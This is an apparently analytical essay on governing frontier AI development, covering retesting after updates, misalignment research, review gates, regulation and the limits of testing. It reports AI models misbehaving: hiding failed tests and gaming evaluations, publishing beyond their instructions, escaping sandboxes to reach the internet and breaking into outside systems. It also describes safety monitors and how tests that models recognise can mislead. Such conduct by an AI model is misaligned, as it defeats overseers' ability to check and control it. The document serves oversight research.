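A hash can confirm that a model's weights are unchanged, but the same weights may behave differently under a different system prompt. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. On the eight standard questions, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt told the same model to format each answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3%.

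Later repairs can hide the problem too. Wang and colleagues found that brief training on secure code almost eliminated misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, about ten times the standard rate. Even at that low rate, a popular model could give many misaligned answers because it answers so many coding questions.

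*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it brittle, and traced most of the apparent speed of repair in its own experiments to the length of the training answers. Once the lengths matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair. If anything, this brittleness makes configuration control harder, because if answer length can affect how a model turns out, a developer has to track details that seem unrelated to safety.

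What a developer compares before and after an update also matters. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets, with 3,202 items on eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery of the user. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could have very different mixes of misbehaviour. A developer that watched only the overall rate might miss a rise in deception if another kind of misbehaviour became rarer.

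Most of these experiments used deliberately bad data, which makes them a harsher test than an ordinary update. When Wang and colleagues instead trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks, it deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often but did not become broadly misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues argue that real training sets contain some bad examples diluted by good ones, and the standard questions missed misalignment in models trained on such mixtures. A typical update will probably do much less damage than training on insecure code did to GPT-4o, but the experiments still justify retesting behaviour that an update was not meant to affect.

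### What interpretability adds

Interpretability researchers study how a network works internally. If they could locate a function within the network, developers might recover something like an allocated baseline.

Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. They compared GPT-4o before and after the harmful training and selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most. They then strengthened or weakened individual features and found ten that strongly affected misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", responded to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

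The feature also gave an early warning, becoming more active when only 5% of the training data was bad and the behavioural tests still showed no misalignment. For code, the tests detected mild misalignment only when 75% of the data was bad.

Wang and colleagues found the link between the toxic persona feature and misbehaviour after the model had been trained. Nobody had assigned misbehaviour to that feature, and nothing keeps it there. The feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, and different training sets activated different mixtures of features. Wang and colleagues also note that their task was easier because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, could reproduce it readily, and were comparing a model before and after a short round of training.

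*An Emergent Mirage* later reported only limited evidence for stable internal signs of the effect, and in November 2026 Domingues and colleagues still described its cause as contested. An internal feature can be a useful warning sign, but a developer can't yet use it to decide which old tests remain valid after an update.

### More ability from the same weights

Test results can go out of date even if nobody touches the weights. Users find better prompts, connect new tools or let the model work for longer. Suppose that a model writes a working exploit for some program in 5% of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt records 5%. An attacker who allows 50, and has a program that checks whether each exploit works, will succeed far more often. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

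1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

OpenAI treats the result of a one-time capability test of a frontier model as a lower bound on what people may get the model to do.

Ordinary configuration management treats evidence as valid until someone changes an item. But an outsider can publish a better prompting method that makes a model's test results out of date, even though the developer has no change to log. Test results therefore need something like an expiry date. A developer can at least limit the tools and number of attempts available to users on its own service, but it can't limit either for people who run published weights themselves.

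### Models that build their successors

In ISO 15288, an older model that writes training data for a newer one is an enabling system. The standard also applies to an enabling system when an organisation treats it as a system in its own right. A developer that treated the older model this way would keep it under much the same control as the product. The developer would record which version wrote each batch of data, with which prompts and filters, and test that version for faults it could pass on to the newer one.

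The record is most useful when a developer discovers a fault later. Suppose it finds that model B sometimes hides failed tests in the code it writes. The log shows that B wrote 40,000 training examples for model C, and C graded the reinforcement learning of model D. The developer now knows it has to retest both C and D, much as an airline uses serial numbers to find every aircraft with a bolt from a bad batch.

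Reading the data would not be a sufficient check. Schreiber and Goldstein cite research in which misalignment passed from one model to another through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Domingues and colleagues list studies in which harmless or unrelated data caused emergent misalignment, so an inspector could read every example and find nothing wrong. Code is easier to control, because people can read and test it, and version-control software already logs every change. Review is the weak point, because if a closely related model checks the code, it may miss the same mistakes as the model that wrote it.

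Models that grade tests are enabling systems too, and their versions affect the measurements. Schreiber and Goldstein had two models score the same 100 answers and found only moderate agreement. A developer that upgrades its grader between two releases can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from the model or the grader unless it rescores the old answers with the new grader.

Control is hardest where agents run experiments and choose what to try next. A log can record what they changed, but someone would still have to read enough of it to notice a bad choice.

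### Rules for deciding when to test again

Developers cannot repeat every test after every change, so they need a rule for deciding which changes matter. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has one for medical devices that contain AI. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a manufacturer can submit a plan of future changes for approval along with the device. The plan has three parts, which FDA's August 2025 version of the guidance keeps.

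For software that assesses whether a mole might be cancerous, the *description of modifications* lists the planned changes, such as retraining on photographs from newer phones. The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will collect the data, retrain, test and release the update, including the scores it must reach. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. If the retrained software misses its required score, releasing it anyway would deviate from the plan, and the FDA could seize the product.

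Frontier developers could copy the practice of setting acceptance scores before an update exists, when nobody yet has a reason to lower them. The rest of the scheme transfers less well because it depends on a stated intended use and on changes that the manufacturer can describe in advance, and a general-purpose model has neither to the same degree. A plan for the mole software also doesn't need to check whether retraining made it malicious. The FDA has moved carefully even with narrow devices. According to Healthcare Dive, an agency official said in November 2024 that the FDA had authorised change plans but not yet any adaptive AI device.

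The safety rules in the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, require a developer to justify accepting a model's risks in a written report. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code's examples include further post-training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, serious incidents, and outside developments that cast doubt on the original tests.

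A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before putting the new version on the market, but it may reuse any parts of the old assessment that still apply. If something else prompts the new assessment, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish it. With some exceptions, the developer's most capable models also need an updated report every six months, which in effect gives each report an expiry date. Between full assessments, developers run lighter tests at trigger points they define themselves, for example by time or training compute.

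The Code of Practice treats prompts, tools and computing power as part of what a developer has to track, which a rule based on hashes would not. It is less strict about enabling systems, since developers need only outline how they plan to use other AI models in further development over the next six months. It also requires developers to keep detailed records of safety work for at least ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

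The word "materially" is the weak point, because the developer is the first to judge what is material. OpenAI's framework limits that freedom a little: when the company accepts a model's risks, it also documents foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold. These conditions are most useful if they are specific, such as "if the model solves more than 40% of our hardest cyber tasks". A condition like "if capabilities increase significantly" would leave people to argue later about what counts as significant.

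### One update, worked through

Suppose a company sells a coding assistant, Release 1, and plans Release 2. It has fine-tuned the model on 20,000 code-repair examples written by an older model, added a tool that lets the assistant run commands, and raised the time limit for a task from ten minutes to two hours. The classifier and access terms stay the same.

The Code lists all three kinds of change as examples of what can undermine a justification, so the company reviews its old evidence to see what still applies.

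| Evidence for Release 1 | Does it carry over to Release 2? |
|---|---|
| The classifier caught 97% of a fixed set of dangerous requests | Yes, for typed requests, but not for text that arrives through the new tool |
| Outside experts approved the security of the weight storage | Yes, if the new weights go into the same storage |
| The model scored 0.62 on a biology test with a cutoff of 0.80 | No, because the weights have changed |
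| The model solved 31% of cyber tasks within ten minutes | No, because the weights, the tool and the time limit have all changed |
| The model gave deceptive answers to 0.5% of test questions | No, and the company should add questions that resemble the new training data |

The company reruns the tests. The biology score is almost unchanged at 0.63. The cyber score rises to 46%. The company had decided beforehand that a five-point rise would count as material, so it carries out a full cyber assessment. The deception rate is still 0.5% on the old questions but 3% on questions that ask for code. Using its data log, the company traces the higher rate to 900 examples in which the older model had concealed failed tests. It removes those examples and retrains from Release 1.

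The retrained model has a new hash, so the results for the first attempt no longer apply to it. The company repeats the biology, cyber and deception tests. Deception in code is back to 0.5%, but the cyber score is still 46%, so the company tightens its limits on the command tool and tests those too. Under the Code, it must finish all this before Release 2 goes on sale, then give the EU's AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of confirming it. The pre-sale requirement concerns the market, so it would not by itself stop the company's own staff from using the new version earlier.

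A month after release, an outside researcher publishes a method that raises the score to 60% by splitting up the cyber tasks. Every hash, prompt and setting is unchanged since release, but the cyber assessment no longer holds. The company has to update the assessment within a reasonable time, while customers continue to use the model.

The result also depended on the five-point trigger. With a 20-point trigger, the rise from 31% to 46% would not have counted as material. The Code lets the developer choose the trigger, so it matters who in the company sets it and who has to approve the changed model.

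## Where development can be stopped for review, and who can stop it

The third premise is that reviews happen before the danger arises and that someone can refuse to proceed. The large developers all review their models before release, and OpenAI now also wants evidence before major training runs and before its staff can use a model freely. During 2026, OpenAI stopped work or held back a model at least six times. About half of these stops came after something had gone wrong, and OpenAI itself made the decision each time.

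### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's scheme, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A safety review of the model and its safeguards must precede each move to the next stage. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI may stop training or call off a release if the evidence falls short, so the reviews can act as gates.

| Stage | What the model does | Main evidence | If the evidence falls short |
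|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Trains and takes tests in isolated environments | A safety argument before major training runs; tests of the containment | OpenAI holds or stops the run |
| Internal deployment | Works for staff, outside isolation | Tests of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model | The model stays in isolation |
| External deployment | Serves customers | Wider tests, simulated attacks, alerts from internal use and, for the most capable models, outside testing | OpenAI delays or drops the release |

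Reviewers at the research stage have no finished model to examine, which was Colonel Maxwell's complaint about McNamara's early gate. They can, however, examine the containment and the plans for the run. 李, in *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in September that the company had begun writing safety cases before starting reinforcement learning runs that it expects to raise capabilities substantially.

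OpenAI gives three reasons for treating research as dangerous. Models in research have not yet had all the safety training and reviews that a public release requires. Researchers sometimes use them on a much larger scale than customers do, as when OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work together on a mathematical problem about the flow of fluids. And during training, models take a vast number of actions that nobody reads one by one. A model in research can therefore be more dangerous than the version that later goes on sale.

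An approval at the start of a run also goes out of date, because the model keeps changing until the run ends. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes OpenAI's second rule, which addresses this. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word, and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. The teams then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't.

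The rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. In an ordinary review, a worried engineer often has to convince everyone else that there is a problem, which is hard to do at short notice. The drawbacks are some needless stops and the computing power needed for monitoring, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models.

It is less clear how well the 30-minute rule works in practice. The agent that reached the internet on 20 September kept running for two and a half hours, so if the rule applied to that alarm, the teams took several times longer than it allows. The 35-second halt helps only after somebody has decided to stop.

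Before a model leaves isolation for internal deployment, testers look for specific failures, such as bypassing security restrictions. They also replay records of past work by Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to handle the company's real tasks. These replays are more realistic than invented test questions, but they may include few of the longer tasks that only the new model can do, because people gave the original work to earlier models.

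**External deployment.** Before release, OpenAI runs a wider set of alignment and safety tests and publishes the results in a system card. It also reviews the alerts from internal use. Each stage thus supplies evidence for the next, much as a preliminary design review prepares for a critical design review. After release, when the public is already exposed, investigators look for misuse across accounts, and OpenAI can restrict users or change safeguards.

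OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's senior staff, may examine the decision at any stage but is not required to. A defence programme has a list of reviews that managers must hold unless someone with authority waives them. A similar list would make it easier to tell when OpenAI had skipped a review.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic tests snapshots of a model during training and judges the release candidate against the company's capability thresholds. Until February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy also committed it to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to make it safe. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic "dialed back that language". The revised policy relies more on risk reports, which are periodic assessments of the danger from Anthropic's models as a group.

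A periodic report can reveal problems that a release review misses, such as those in how staff use several models together. But work continues while Anthropic writes the report, so the report is a technical review, not a gate. Outsiders can still challenge a published report, as METR did in October when it criticised Anthropic's evidence on misalignment.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) sets "critical capability levels" for dangerous abilities and calls for early-warning tests meant to alert the company before a model reaches one. If a model reaches a level, the company reviews a safety case before releasing it. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the same review applies before large-scale internal deployment. Internal councils approve the company's response. A capability found in testing triggers the review, so the review comes after at least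 some training and is better suited to preventing harm from the model's use than harm during training.

### Whether the reviews came before the danger

In the clearest case of a review passing a model too early, OpenAI's staff tried out a model in the first half of 2026 that could work for hours or days. The company had tested it beforehand, but largely with evaluations suited to models that work for shorter periods. OpenAI found that a sequence of actions could lead to an outcome nobody would have approved, even when each action looked acceptable on its own. The model also got worse at remembering its instructions as a task went on, and it often kept looking for a way around obstacles that had stopped earlier models.

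OpenAI paused access, trained the model to retain instructions for longer and built a monitor that follows an entire session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the sessions that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be low severity. By 20 July it had restored limited access, and had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the weeks since.

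The replay is limited evidence because a model does not always repeat its mistakes. If a mistake has a 20% chance of recurring in each replay, there is about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that it will not appear in any of ten replays, in which case the monitor cannot catch it.

OpenAI's limited internal use of the model resembles the first flights of a new aircraft, which test pilots fly gently until engineers have examined the data and let them go faster or higher. The internal use did expose faults before the model reached customers. But a test flight takes place over a cleared range, whereas OpenAI's testing affected people outside the company. In one internal evaluation, the long-running model published a result on a public website, although its instructions were to post only to the company's internal messaging service. OpenAI quickly withdrew the result, but several outsiders had already copied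 the idea into their own work. The result was harmless (a faster way to train a small language model), but OpenAI could not have taken back a harmful one either.

OpenAI's other stops in 2026 were a mixture of prevention and reaction.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or held back | Reason | Before or after the harm or failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By mid-July | Staff access to the long-running model | Unwanted actions in internal use | After |
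| July | Research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access | A security incident during an evaluation | After |
| 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls | Early evidence of "Critical" cyber ability | Before |
| Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run until further notice | The July incident and the evidence about Astra | Some of each |
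| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent in training reached the internet | After |
| 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not stay reliably within its authority | Before |

OpenAI's decision on 7 August to slow development of Astra is the best example of a gate that worked in time. The company had only preliminary evidence that Astra was dangerous and did not reach a firm conclusion until 1 September. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI slowed development because its Preparedness Framework required it to do so until the right safeguards were in place. It launched Astra in early September, about four weeks after the decision.

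The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated version, is the other clear success. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company was trying to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) describes as staying within scope and authorisation. The review assessed how the model behaved, whereas most published thresholds concern only what a model is able to do, so a company that relied on them alone might have released Astra.

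The three stops that came too late have a common cause. The model was already acting on real computers, in a test, in training or for a few members of staff, and the people in charge regarded that activity as contained. The gates that worked in time either came before a release or were based on a measured capability. On this record, OpenAI is better at deciding whether a model is ready to leave a stage than whether the stage is safe to begin. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) likewise warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

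OpenAI seems to have drawn the same lesson. In August it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and tested on a smaller scale to look for more evidence of alignment. This is the closest thing at a frontier developer to a gate before the main spending. It depends on small runs resembling large ones, which is uncertain, but evidence from small runs is still better than no evidence until the large run is under way.

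### Who decides

In a defence programme, the acquirer can refuse to approve a review, pay, or accept the product. It can also watch the work. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, points out that the Pentagon stations Defense Contract Management Agency staff inside contractors' plants, while AI developers police themselves.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The leaders with the everyday power to refuse are therefore also responsible for the revenue that a refusal would cost.

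An acquirer is not a perfect judge either. Air Force officers wanted their missiles quickly and sometimes overstated how well the missiles worked. More importantly, a customer looks after its own interests. A bank that buys a model will check that it handles the bank's data correctly, but has little reason to check whether it could help someone attack a hospital. So even a very demanding customer would provide only part of the review that frontier developers lack, and they would still need a reviewer acting for people outside the sale.

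Inside the company, much depends on whether staff feel able to report bad news. Beaumont's account of GPT-6.1 suggests that OpenAI's researchers could do so in September. But *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a less encouraging *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

Three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, also wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies a week after the company dismissed them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warn that their former colleagues have become afraid to speak openly and to work with outside experts. One of the three had co-led the programme on safety cases, and another had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the July incident. The letter gives only their side of a disputed dismissal. But if staff now hesitate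 to tell outsiders about problems, OpenAI's other arrangements for independent review will also work less well.

#### The board committee

The Safety and Security Committee probably has the strongest formal power of anyone connected with OpenAI. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Under terms the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated in October 2025, the committee can demand further safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds.

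The committee's independence is more doubtful. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page by critics of the company, counts only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who do not also sit on the profit-making company's board. They are Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined in September 2026, and Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee. Having an outsider as chair helps, but the committee still depends on what the company's staff tell it. Directors who get only monthly updates on a training run would also hear about a problem too late to stop a run that goes wrong within an afternoon.

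#### Assessors inside the company

In November, OpenAI started a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work on its premises. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they evaluate model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The pilot's rules cover conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication of findings.

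The assessors on OpenAI's premises are the closest thing in the industry to the Pentagon's inspectors. They can look at work in progress and ask an engineer what happened instead of relying on a prepared summary. However, a Pentagon inspector works for the customer, while these assessors are there at OpenAI's invitation. Their stated job is to evaluate, which doesn't include a right to stop anything. If they publish an unfavourable finding, public pressure may be enough to stop a release, but probably not a training run that finishes before the finding appears.

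The American policy proposal would go further by placing independent examiners inside AI companies under federal authority, as is done in bank and nuclear supervision. Government agencies would also publish a common scale of hazards, with safeguards for each level, within six months. Examiners could then check a model against rules that its developer had not written.

#### Government testing

Government institutes in the United States and Britain test some models before release. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits them with improvements to the company's systems, including work on safeguards against biological misuse. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has also let outside laboratories examine early checkpoints, which gives them more time than a finished model would.

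The institutes have expertise that an ordinary customer lacks, and they have no sales to lose, but they have no veto. The AI Security Institute states that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers, and the White House learned of the Astra delay in August because OpenAI chose to tell it. The institutes' tests can inform the decision at a gate, but the developer still makes that decision.

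### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or to use one extensively inside the company. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The law therefore covers a stage of development that product law normally does not.

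*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the law lets them design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. Ziosi and colleagues regard SB 53 as a first step and want California to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

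SB 53 never requires a developer to get the state's permission. A developer can decide that its model is safe enough, publish the required documents and release it. If the developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that earns billions. The provision also makes a firm promise to pause enforceable by the state, so a cautious lawyer would advise a company to promise less.

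Developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice undertake to proceed with development, sale or use only if they have judged the systemic risks acceptable, and to report that judgement to the EU's AI Office. The Code is voluntary, but signing it is one way to show compliance with the AI Act, which is legally binding. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and its timetable gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. The Commission's enforcement powers include fines and, in serious cases, orders to restrict or withdraw a model.

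A power to withdraw a model from the European market looks much like an acquirer's power to reject a product. It is more useful after release than before, because no official has to approve the model first. It also seems unable to stop a training run in another country unless the developer wants to sell the resulting model in Europe.

OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how it meets both sets of rules. It notes that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal thresholds for computing power. A model could therefore trigger a review required by law but not an internal one, or the reverse. ISO 15288 would let a company run both reviews through one process, if the records show which criteria each decision used.

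These laws are already a fair substitute for a defence contract in organising records and responsibilities. They require developers to document how they make decisions, and an outside authority can penalise developers who don't follow what they documented. The laws do much less to set decision points, because the developer still chooses where most of them fall and what counts as failure.

### Whether a promise to stop can bind

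People who doubt voluntary gates can point to Anthropic. For years its commitment to pause was the best-known promise of this kind, but the company dropped it before ever having to act on it. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic maintained that its own guardrails prevent the behaviour that might call for such a pause. Outsiders could not easily tell whether Anthropic was safer or simply less willing to stop.

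An example with invented figures makes Anthropic's reasoning easier to judge. Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to delay a model for three months of safety work, and each values that work at $1 billion. If both delay, each loses $0.5 billion in sales. If only one delays, it loses $3 billion in sales to the other.

| | The other developer delays | The other developer releases |
|---|---|---|
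| **Delay** | +$0.5 billion | −$2 billion |
| **Release** | +$3 billion | 0 |

Both developers would rather delay together than release together, but each makes more money by releasing, whatever the other does. A developer that promises to delay regardless is promising to take the $2 billion loss, which its investors will notice. An agreement to delay is stable only if each developer can see what the other is doing and is penalized for breaking it.

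The table leaves out harm to other people, which a decent company would count, and a reputation for safety, which may win customers. If a company values either one enough, delaying becomes worthwhile even if no other company delays. That may partly explain OpenAI's pauses, which came in a year when the theory would have predicted none.

Those pauses are the best evidence on the other side. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing at the Critical threshold, and that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. So a written promise, made years earlier when it required no sacrifice, does seem to have changed what the company did, even though OpenAI said the new security work brought great cost and delay to its research. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’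 cyber risk* adds that the company had already tightened its controls in June as its models neared the top threshold for biology.

This is limited evidence. The two pauses in training lasted about two weeks each, and Astra still came out in September. OpenAI also had a public incident to answer for, and decided to rewrite its framework while the model was under review. The record so far contains no clear example of a harder test, in which the evidence is ambiguous, no incident has become public and a rival is about to release something better.

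A strict rule can also stop work needed for safety. The September pause covered evaluation as well as training, and evaluation is how a developer learns whether it can safely restart. In August, OpenAI dealt with a similar problem by moving safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first. Any binding gate would need a similar exception for safety work, and someone would have to check that ordinary development was not passed off as safety research.

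By the autumn OpenAI was arguing that the gates should apply to everyone. 李 reports that it was in talks with Anthropic and Google about a body to set industry standards. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits, with *perplexity* as a shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and OpenAI, proposed limits on how capable AI systems may become relative to people. According to a summary by ai-today.org, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards are adequate before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor the model.

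Perplexity is a way of expressing loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^loss

Here the loss is an average per token, which is a word or part of one. A loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, so the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Perplexity suits an early gate because a developer can calculate it with little compute throughout pretraining, before anyone has built a test for some new danger. Rival developers could also compare results if they agreed on the text and on how to adjust for their different tokenizers. But models with the same perplexity can have different abilities when their training data differ, as they do between rival companies. Reinforcement learning can also make a model far more capable without improving its perplexity. OpenAI proposes using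 other tests alongside perplexity, which seems necessary.

The proposal would address the problem in the table because each developer could see roughly how far along the others were. It also suits OpenAI, which says that pausing alone put it at a competitive disadvantage. The proposal does not yet specify the first threshold or what a developer must do to pass, the two things a gate most needs. An industry body would also still have to decide what happens to a member that fails the review but continues development.

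In September, OpenAI also urged Congress to adopt mandatory national rules. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these would include independent assessment and gates before deployment. A gate before deployment would cover cases like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back although no law required it to. But it would have come too late for the breach eight days earlier, when the model was still in training.

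## What testing a model can show

The fourth premise is that tests can show that a system meets its requirements. Tests are good at revealing faults but much worse at showing that no serious fault remains. They are therefore more useful at decision points, where one bad result can be enough reason to stop, than as evidence that a model is safe.

### Understanding a system and sampling its behaviour

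Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish how rarely a critical system will fail from how confident anyone can be in that figure. For the worst failures in aviation, the target can be less than one per billion hours. Engineers get most of their confidence in such a figure from understanding the design. They can read an autopilot's code and trace each path by which a bad sensor reading could reach the controls, then run tests to check that they have understood the design correctly.

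Nobody can yet do this with a model's weights, so developers treat the model as a black box, feeding in inputs and judging the outputs. Some tests use a random sample of tasks, while in *red-teaming* people try to provoke bad behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a team can't get from everyday reliability to the reliability a critical system needs just by running more of these tests. For random samples, a short calculation shows why.

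### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose a developer requires that its coding agent never delete files outside the project it is working on. Testers give the agent n tasks, and it passes all of them. If the agent really fails in a share p of tasks, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

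After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The same formula gives the 119 flights that a missile tester would have needed to support a failure rate below about 2.5%. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. To show that a classifier catches at least 99.9% of dangerous requests, a developer therefore needs to test it on about 3,000 such requests without a miss, or about 4,700 with one miss.

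At 100 million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 100,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 clean tests can't show that. Whether this bound is good enough depends on the kind of failure. Formatting a table badly 100,000 times a day would be a nuisance, but giving useful advice on making a pathogen would be intolerable even at a tiny fraction of that rate.

To support a failure rate below one in a billion per hour, a tester would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for one system. Two papers from 1993 concluded that testing software for this long is infeasible. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA also rejected the apparent shortcut of having several teams write the same program and comparing the outputs. The teams may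 make related mistakes, so a tester cannot simply multiply the programs' failure rates.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, looked at what a clean record says about the future. For someone who starts with no particular opinion about the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure, the chance of another s clean hours is

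t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and about a 1% chance of running another 100,000. A feasible amount of testing can therefore support a claim of one failure per billion hours only if engineers already had strong reasons to believe it, and those reasons have to come from knowledge of the design.

AI developers have the advantage of being able to copy the system. A million copies running at once would accumulate 3 billion hours in about four months, which would be very expensive but conceivable. The greater difficulty is that the formula assumes the trials are independent and resemble real use.

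What a search of test results finds depends on which trials it covers. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have had such access, and found three of the cases. The fourth was in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as severe.

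The first search gives a rate of one case in 47,000, and the last gives one in 120 million. The second rate is much lower, but about 98% of the transcripts in the last search showed no sign of internet access, so the models had little or no opportunity to do the same thing. A developer could lower such a rate indefinitely by adding more transcripts like these.

### Users, uses and tests that a model recognises

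Users who want a model to misbehave choose their inputs deliberately. Suppose one phrasing in a million gets past a safeguard. A tester who tries 3,000 random phrasings has a 0.3% chance of finding one that works. An attacker keeps changing the wording until something works, then uses it every time and perhaps publishes it. Among people who have that wording, the failure rate is close to 100%, although the model has not changed. Red-teaming imitates the attacker's search, but a failed search shows only that this team did not get past the safeguard with the time and tools it had.

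The mix of ordinary uses also changes. A sample of last month's traffic, like OpenAI's replays of past Codex work, may contain few of the longer jobs that customers will give a better model.

A tester also has to assume that the system behaves the same way in a test as in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars did not, because engineers had programmed them to recognise emissions tests. A model might learn something similar without anyone intending it, if training rewards good behaviour in situations that look like tests. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training just taught the models to game them.

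A model that treats its surroundings as a simulation may act more recklessly because no real person seems to be at risk, so the test overstates the danger. If the model instead detects that its own conduct is being tested, it may behave better than usual, which would lead the test to understate the danger.

### The AI Security Institute's investigation

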